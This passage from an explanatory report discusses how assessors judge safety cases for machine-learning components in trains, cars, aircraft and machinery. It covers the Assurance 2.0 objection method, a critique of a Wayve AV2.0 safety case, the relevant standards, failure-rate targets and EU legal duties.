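The assessor should not accept the claim while the third objection is unresolved. The railway could run the trains with a driver on board while it collects more records, or add a conventional sensor that can detect unstaged types. A safety case that listed only the 6,000 successful approaches would not show that such a step was necessary.

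The method works only if the people who raise objections want to find faults. If the developers write the objections, they can choose easy ones to answer. An assessor should therefore have objections from people who did not build the system, such as train drivers, maintenance staff and testers from another company. Yu and colleagues also refer to attempts to generate objections with language models. This might produce more objections, but someone still has to judge which ones matter.

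Chen and colleagues show how difficult the method is to apply on a large scale. They divide the safety case for a self-driving car into requirements, testing and the period after release, and divide these three parts into a total of 15 stages of work. Each stage has five sub-cases on people, tools, materials, methods and the organisation, and five more on how well the developers have checked each of these. That makes 150 sub-cases, not counting any objections.

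The example is AV2.0, a driving system by the British company Wayve, where one of the researchers works. A single neural network performs the whole driving task, so the developers cannot argue separately about perception, planning and control. Chen and colleagues present three of the 15 worksheets: one on requirements documents, one on the testers' qualifications and one on methods for monitoring the cars. The evidence consists of items such as CVs, review reports and audits. It could support a claim that Wayve organises its work properly, but the worksheets contain no test results for the car.

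They also have no column for objections, although these are the main innovation of Assurance 2.0. In one row, the claim about the people who run the tests refers instead to the people who set up the test environment, apparently because of a copying error. Such a mistake is easy to miss among 150 similar sub-cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative criteria are insufficient for complex evidence, and that Assurance 2.0 still has trouble dealing with objections and confirmation bias in practice.

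### What the standards ask an assessor to judge

Developers are fairly free to choose the form of the argument, but the applicable standards influence which claims it has to contain. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a follow-up to TR 5469, would apply across industries. ISO/IEC plans to put requirements in Part 1. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 provides guidance, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3* describes Part 3 as examples of application. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Developers can use the draft for orientation, but it may still change before publication.

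ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024 adds a life cycle for AI to the existing standards for road vehicles. The US standard UL 4600 is built around the safety case and contains long lists of topics that the case should address.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with a concept paper on machine learning that assists people. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls this paper EASA's first usable guidance. A second issue in 2024 extended the guidance to systems that share tasks with people. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have drafted a joint development standard for AI in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324.

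European railways have required safety cases for signalling under EN 50129 for many years. Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 also requires a risk assessment for significant changes to the railway, and an independent body must examine that assessment.

| Text | What the assessor has to judge | Legal force | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Whether the methods and safeguards suit the AI and its role in the safety function | Voluntary | From the functional safety standard used with it |
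| ISO/PAS 8800 | Whether the requirements for the AI follow from the vehicle's hazards, and whether data, tests and monitoring support them | Voluntary | The developer derives it |
| UL 4600 | Whether the safety case covers all relevant topics and the evidence supports it | Voluntary, unless an authority or contract requires it | None |
| EASA guidance and ARP6983/ED-324 | Whether the data, training and tests are rigorous enough for the severity of a failure, and whether people can work safely with the system | Guidance, which an authority can accept as a way of meeting binding rules | From the limits per flight hour for the aircraft |
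| EN 50129 | Whether the safety case shows that the railway system meets its safety integrity level | Voluntary in itself, but railways often require it | Limits for each level |
| Regulation 402/2013 | Whether the railway has identified the hazards of a change and controls the risks | Binding in the EU | 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for certain technical systems |

None of these texts gives a general error rate for trained models. Their figures apply to whole functions or systems, so the developer has to derive the model's share and justify the derivation.

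The hazard analysis determines which of the two railway values applies, and they differ by a factor of 100. Under the regulation, as amended in 2015, a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour is enough if a failure typically endangers very few people. The stricter value of 10⁻⁹ applies if a failure can directly cause an accident with many deaths. A collision between a freight train and a car fits the first description, but one with a full bus on a level crossing fits the second. If an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, the stricter value would allow the detector to miss one obstacle in 100,000. If the model were allotted half of this allowance, testing it would require 600,000 approaches without a miss, which would take 82 years at 20 a day.

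Like IEC 61508, the regulation requires developers to control systematic failures through suitable quality and safety processes. It has no separate category for errors made by a model that works as designed, so the developer and the assessor have to agree on how to count them.

### Legal duties in the EU

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) defines safety components to include both those that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. A component can therefore fall under the definition even if its developers have assigned it no safety integrity level.

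An AI safety component counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it belongs to a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess. The Act also classifies safety components as high-risk if they are used in operating road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable and representative data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The provider must also state how accurate the system is, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

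Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

The AI Act's detailed duties do not apply directly to railway equipment, aircraft or road vehicles. The binding requirements for the freight train's detector therefore still come from railway law, though the European Commission has to take the Act's duties into account when it writes new railway rules.

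A machine guard falls under the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027 and does not cover trains. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve an independent body in certifying it. Autonomous machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for one year.

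It is unclear whether a network with fixed parameters is "self-evolving", because its behaviour developed through training but no longer changes in use. Manufacturers have an incentive to read the term narrowly, since they may then avoid the outside assessment. They should settle the question with an assessment body before they complete the design. They should also check the amended AI Act for duties that apply directly to machinery, because the Omnibus changed more than the dates.
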